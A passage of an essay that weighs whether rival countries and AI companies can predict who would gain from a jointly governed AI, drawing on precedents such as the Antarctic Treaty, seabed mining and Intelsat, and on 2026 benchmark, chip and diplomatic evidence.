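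The treaty did not cover mining. Interest in Antarctic minerals grew in the 1970s, after oil prices rose and a research ship found traces of gas under the Ross Sea. The parties adopted rules for mining in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify them. In 1991 the parties signed a protocol that banned mining instead. From 2048, any of the treaty's voting members can call a conference to review the ban. The original treaty also allowed them to call a review after thirty years, but none of them ever has.

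The treaty has held for more than sixty years, but no discovery in that time has revealed a clear winner. Antarctic minerals remained expensive to reach, so countries gave up little by leaving them alone. A and B could freeze a dispute over an unused resource in the same way, but they would find it much harder to leave a useful AI switched off.

In the 1970s many governments expected companies to start collecting metal-rich nodules from the deep seabed before long. They didn't know how profitable this would be, but they knew which countries had the technology. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 created an authority to license mining in international waters and share the proceeds. It also addressed the problem that a company might know more about a site than the authority did. A company had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value,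 and the authority then chose which part to reserve. A company that divided the area unfairly could therefore lose the better part, although it might still mislead the authority with selective data.

The Convention also limited production and required companies to make their technology available to the authority's own mining enterprise. The United States voted against it, and most Western industrial countries did not ratify it. Metal prices then fell, and commercial mining proved to be much further away than people had expected. In 1994, before any such mining had begun, governments dropped the production limits and the technology requirement, and gave the major economies more power to block decisions. Most industrial countries then joined.

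The original terms failed because the likely winners already knew who they were. Learning that mining would be worth less than they had hoped seems to have made compromise easier, whereas news about who would win might have made it harder. The United States has still not joined. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under American law for mining in international waters, so an agreement made when the profits seemed distant may not have been seriously tested yet.

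### Intelsat's two sets of terms

When eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964, nobody had yet run a commercial communications satellite. The founders didn't know how quickly traffic would grow or how soon European industry would catch up, but they all knew the United States was far ahead. The interim terms gave Comsat, an American company, 61 per cent of the investment and the votes, and put it in charge of managing the system. European governments accepted this partly because they hoped to negotiate the permanent terms from a stronger position.

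Those talks began in 1969, after the satellites had proved their worth. They ended in 1971, and the new terms took effect in 1973, three years later than planned. Each member's investment now depended on how much it used the system, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board, and management was to pass from Comsat to an international staff. The interim terms remained in force until 1973, so the delay prolonged American control but never left the members without an agreement.

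Here the leading country gave up formal power after the technology had succeeded. That is good evidence that a staged review can work, but it doesn't show that a winner will give up what matters most. The United States wanted many countries to use one global network, so it had a reason to keep the others satisfied. It also controlled the rockets, and when France and West Germany needed an American launch for their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, it insisted that they not compete commercially with Intelsat. A leading country might similarly accept fewer votes over a shared AI while keeping control of the chips that run the AI.

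Intelsat remained an intergovernmental organisation until it was privatised in 2001. The rule that kept the old terms in force during the talks may be the part worth copying in the AI version that Forethought proposes. Intelsat is a weaker precedent for the 52 per cent American share, because the other members accepted an American majority only temporarily and later negotiated a limit on American votes.

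### Constitutions written in ignorance

National constitutions have produced winners and losers more often than treaties have. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that constitutions last longer when their drafters don't know how strong each political force will be, because each side then has reason to limit what any winner can do. If the drafters know who is strongest, they are more likely to write rules that suit the current balance of power and fail when it changes.

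Poland's constitution of 1921 fits the second half of his claim. Its drafters made the presidency weak because they expected their opponent Józef Piłsudski to hold it. He declined to stand, then seized power in a coup in 1926. Spain's constitution of 1978 is a partial example of the first half. Members of several parties drafted it, none of the parties had a majority in parliament, and it is still in force. But an election had already shown the drafters roughly how strong each party was, and Spain's hopes of joining the European Community gave them another reason to protect democracy.

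France's 1958 constitution is a counterexample. Charles de Gaulle's supporters wrote it around a strong leader, and everyone knew that leader would be de Gaulle, yet it has lasted for decades after his death. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer when many groups help to write them and when they are detailed and fairly easy to amend. Uncertainty about who will hold power may encourage drafters to include more groups, but this finding doesn't show that uncertainty itself makes constitutions last.

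Poland's settlement of 1989 comes closer to the problem facing A and B. The Communist government and the opposition movement Solidarity agreed to hold an election in which Solidarity could compete for only 35 per cent of the seats in the lower house but every seat in a new Senate. Neither side foresaw that Solidarity would win all the lower-house seats open to it and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. The Communists' smaller allies then changed sides, and within about three months of the election Poland had a government led by Solidarity. The planned division of power had soon collapsed, but the Communists gave up control without a fight. They might have resisted if Moscow had still been willing to send troops to support them.

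## How predictable is it today who a shared AI would empower?

Both sides in Poland badly misjudged how an election would go. Principals considering a shared AI have more evidence, because outsiders test the leading models and publish the results. The results make it fairly easy to tell which country is ahead today, but harder to tell which company is. They are a poor guide to who would win a race, and an even worse guide to who would gain most from a system that all the principals could use.

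### Which company is ahead?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026 it published how long each leading model had stayed at the top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, starting with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which overtook GPT-4. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

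The count overstates how often the lead passes between companies, because a new leading model often comes from the same company as the last one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any improvement as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error.

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were too close on the index to tell which was ahead. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In the edition Epoch AI used for its count, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 0.3 points, and the error range for each model runs from about 158 to 170.

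If the two companies had been negotiating a joint project that month, the published scores would have given neither much reason to expect a better than even chance of coming out ahead. But each would have known what it was about to release, so the companies could have had a good deal of private information that the tied scores didn't reflect. The index also leaves out money, chips and customers, which might matter more in a long race than a few points on a benchmark.

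### Which country is ahead?

Countries are much easier to rank. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model to take the lead since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Seven months is about four times the median lead of a single model, so by the time a Chinese laboratory matched the best American model, newer American models had usually surpassed that model.

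CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a similar result for DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model released in April 2026. It put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of its nine benchmarks were not public, so the developers probably had not trained their models on those answers.

Then, on 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat the best American models in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, and according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), it had "all but erased" the American lead. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which the State of AI Report cites, had also concluded that the performance gap had effectively closed.

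In other tests, however, British and American government evaluators found K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI notes that its estimate of K3's cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The Decoder suggests the weakness may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If so, Moonshot may be better at following a leader closely than at overtaking one.

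Computing power also favours the United States, although people disagree about how much. Washington began cutting China off from the best AI chips in 2022. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own.

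*China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this settles the matter. The Chinese food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese processors. One consultant estimates that a Chinese company can buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. China also has cheaper electricity than many parts of the United States, and less political resistance to new data centres.

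A principal without a leading laboratory also has some protection. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore run a fairly recent model without a deal, so losing a race might be much less terrible than in Forethought's calculation. That protection would disappear if developers stopped publishing their weights, or if a four-month lead became enough for a decisive advantage.

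Some principals are therefore more uncertain than others about whether a shared AI would empower them. Two leading American companies might put their odds close to even. The United States and China could both be uncertain who would win and still agree that the United States was more likely to. A country with few chips and no major laboratory can be almost sure that it won't win.

### How long will today's lead matter?

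Even industry leaders have misjudged how quickly rivals would catch up. Gordon reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model as close to the American frontier as K3 for at least another six months. Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the same article, says that training a model as large as Meituan's on Chinese hardware would have seemed inconceivable when the export controls began. The State of AI Report did better, forecasting that a Chinese laboratory would reach first place on a major leaderboard. K3 arguably fulfilled this forecast, depending on whether a coding leaderboard is broad enough to count.

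The value of a seven-month lead depends on when the race ends, and forecasts of that differ widely. Kreps's and Brundage's timelines, for example, are more than a decade apart. According to Axios, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in April 2026 that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months rather than years away.

A simple model with partly invented numbers shows how much the date matters. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, and that the gap has no tendency to grow or shrink but changes by a random amount each year, with a standard deviation of five months. Whoever has the better model when the race ends takes everything. The chance that the United States still leads after t years is then

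Φ(7/(5√t)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable is less than x standard deviations above its average. The last column applies Forethought's formula for the surplus to those odds.

| Years until the race ends | Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal, out of 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 5,200 |
| 4 | 76% | 8,900 |
| 10 | 67% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 62% | 9,700 |

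The United States is barely willing to accept an equal split if the race will end within a year, but if it will take ten years, the gains from insurance are almost as large as at even odds. So two governments that agree exactly on today's gap could still disagree about who will win if they expect AGI at different times.

The assumption that the gap has no tendency to change is doubtful. K3 might be a sign that China is steadily catching up, or the leader's AI might speed up its own research so much that a seven-month lead becomes impossible to close.

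### Who would get more out of the same model?

Open-weight models are the nearest thing today to a shared AI, since companies in rival countries can run the same system. Almost all Chinese developers release their models this way, and American companies have been quick to benefit. According to Gordon's article, in one week of July 2026 Chinese models handled 57 per cent of the tokens (the units of text that models process) used by American firms on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by having more employees use Chinese models. Cursor, an American start-up, built a coding model on an earlier version of Kimi, a Chinese model.

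The country that builds a model clearly doesn't keep all the benefits. But OpenRouter's figures mostly reflect what software developers do, and a model's share of tokens doesn't measure its share of the value. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, gives Kimi what its technology chief calls "lower-level work". The figures also don't show whether American firms gain more than Chinese firms from the same models.

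An executive at an AI measurement company told Gordon that when a model is free to download, the remaining costs are chips and energy. The United States has better chips, while China has cheaper electricity and can add data centres more easily. An expert quoted by NDTV expects access to computing power and the ability to deploy models to matter as much as model quality. If the two countries shared a model but kept their present hardware, the United States would probably gain more at first. Goldstein and Salib's proposal to divide computing power equally would remove much of that predictable advantage.

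It is hard to forecast what would be left, because that depends on what AI turns out to be good at. China has far more factories, so it might gain more if AI quickly learned to control robots. The United States has larger software companies and spends more on its armed forces, so it might gain more from automated programming or military planning. The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that AI succeeded unexpectedly at protein folding and strategic games, while robots and autonomous vehicles took longer than expected. It adds that tanks, strategic bombing and small drones all performed unexpectedly in war.

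Who a shared AI empowers could depend as much on politics as on technology. In June 2026, American officials briefly cut some foreign users off from Anthropic's most powerful models. George Chen, a consultant at the Asia Group, told Gordon that countries such as Singapore and India now face growing uncertainty about American AI policy. A small country's benefits from a shared project might likewise depend on whether a larger partner kept its access open. The larger partner would know more about its own intentions, so the small country would face more of this uncertainty.

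Shared ignorance is therefore more plausible about the effects of a shared AI than about the outcome of a race between the United States and China. But each principal knows its own industries and armed forces best, so it might privately have a better idea than its partner of what it could do with the system.

### Do the two governments give the same odds?

American leaders talk as if they expect to win. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). By contrast, Xi Jinping said publicly in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He has also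 proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

Xi's remarks and McGuire's account of Chinese confidence fit differing beliefs about the outcome better than shared ignorance of it, though Xi's remarks don't predict a Chinese victory and none of this evidence gives a probability. Chinese companies have also made confident claims about their models. NDTV reports that Alibaba says its Qwen3.8 Max Preview is second only to Claude Fable 5.

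All of these speakers have reasons to say what they do, whatever they believe. A president who sounds certain of winning may discourage rivals and make regulation seem unnecessary. Alibaba wants customers. A government that expected to fall behind would have good reason to call for openness, but so would one that wanted other countries to adopt its models.

Actions are somewhat better evidence, though they are ambiguous too. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A government sure of a lead of many years might not have bothered, but officials could reply that the restrictions preserve the lead. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s. That could mean Beijing trusts its own chip industry to catch up, or that it is willing to fall behind for a while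 to avoid depending on an American supplier.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that nobody can justifiably be confident of winning. States don't know what their rivals have built or stolen, and even their intelligence agencies may not know how much they are missing. It also predicts that rivals will interpret the same uncertainty differently, so that one side's precaution looks like aggression to the other. But greater certainty might not help, because if it became clear who was going to win, the side that expected to lose might take extreme measures, perhaps even nuclear ones. This is the commitment problem again, and a mistaken belief about who was ahead could cause it.

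### What are Washington and Beijing discussing?

The two governments are not negotiating over any of these odds. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said in its account of the talks that AI should remain under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower principle, that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

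Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. This could affect whom a shared AI would strengthen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army would lose some of that speed if commanders had to approve every strike, but could keep most of it if they approved only whole operations.

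Bessent said that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main unfinished business.
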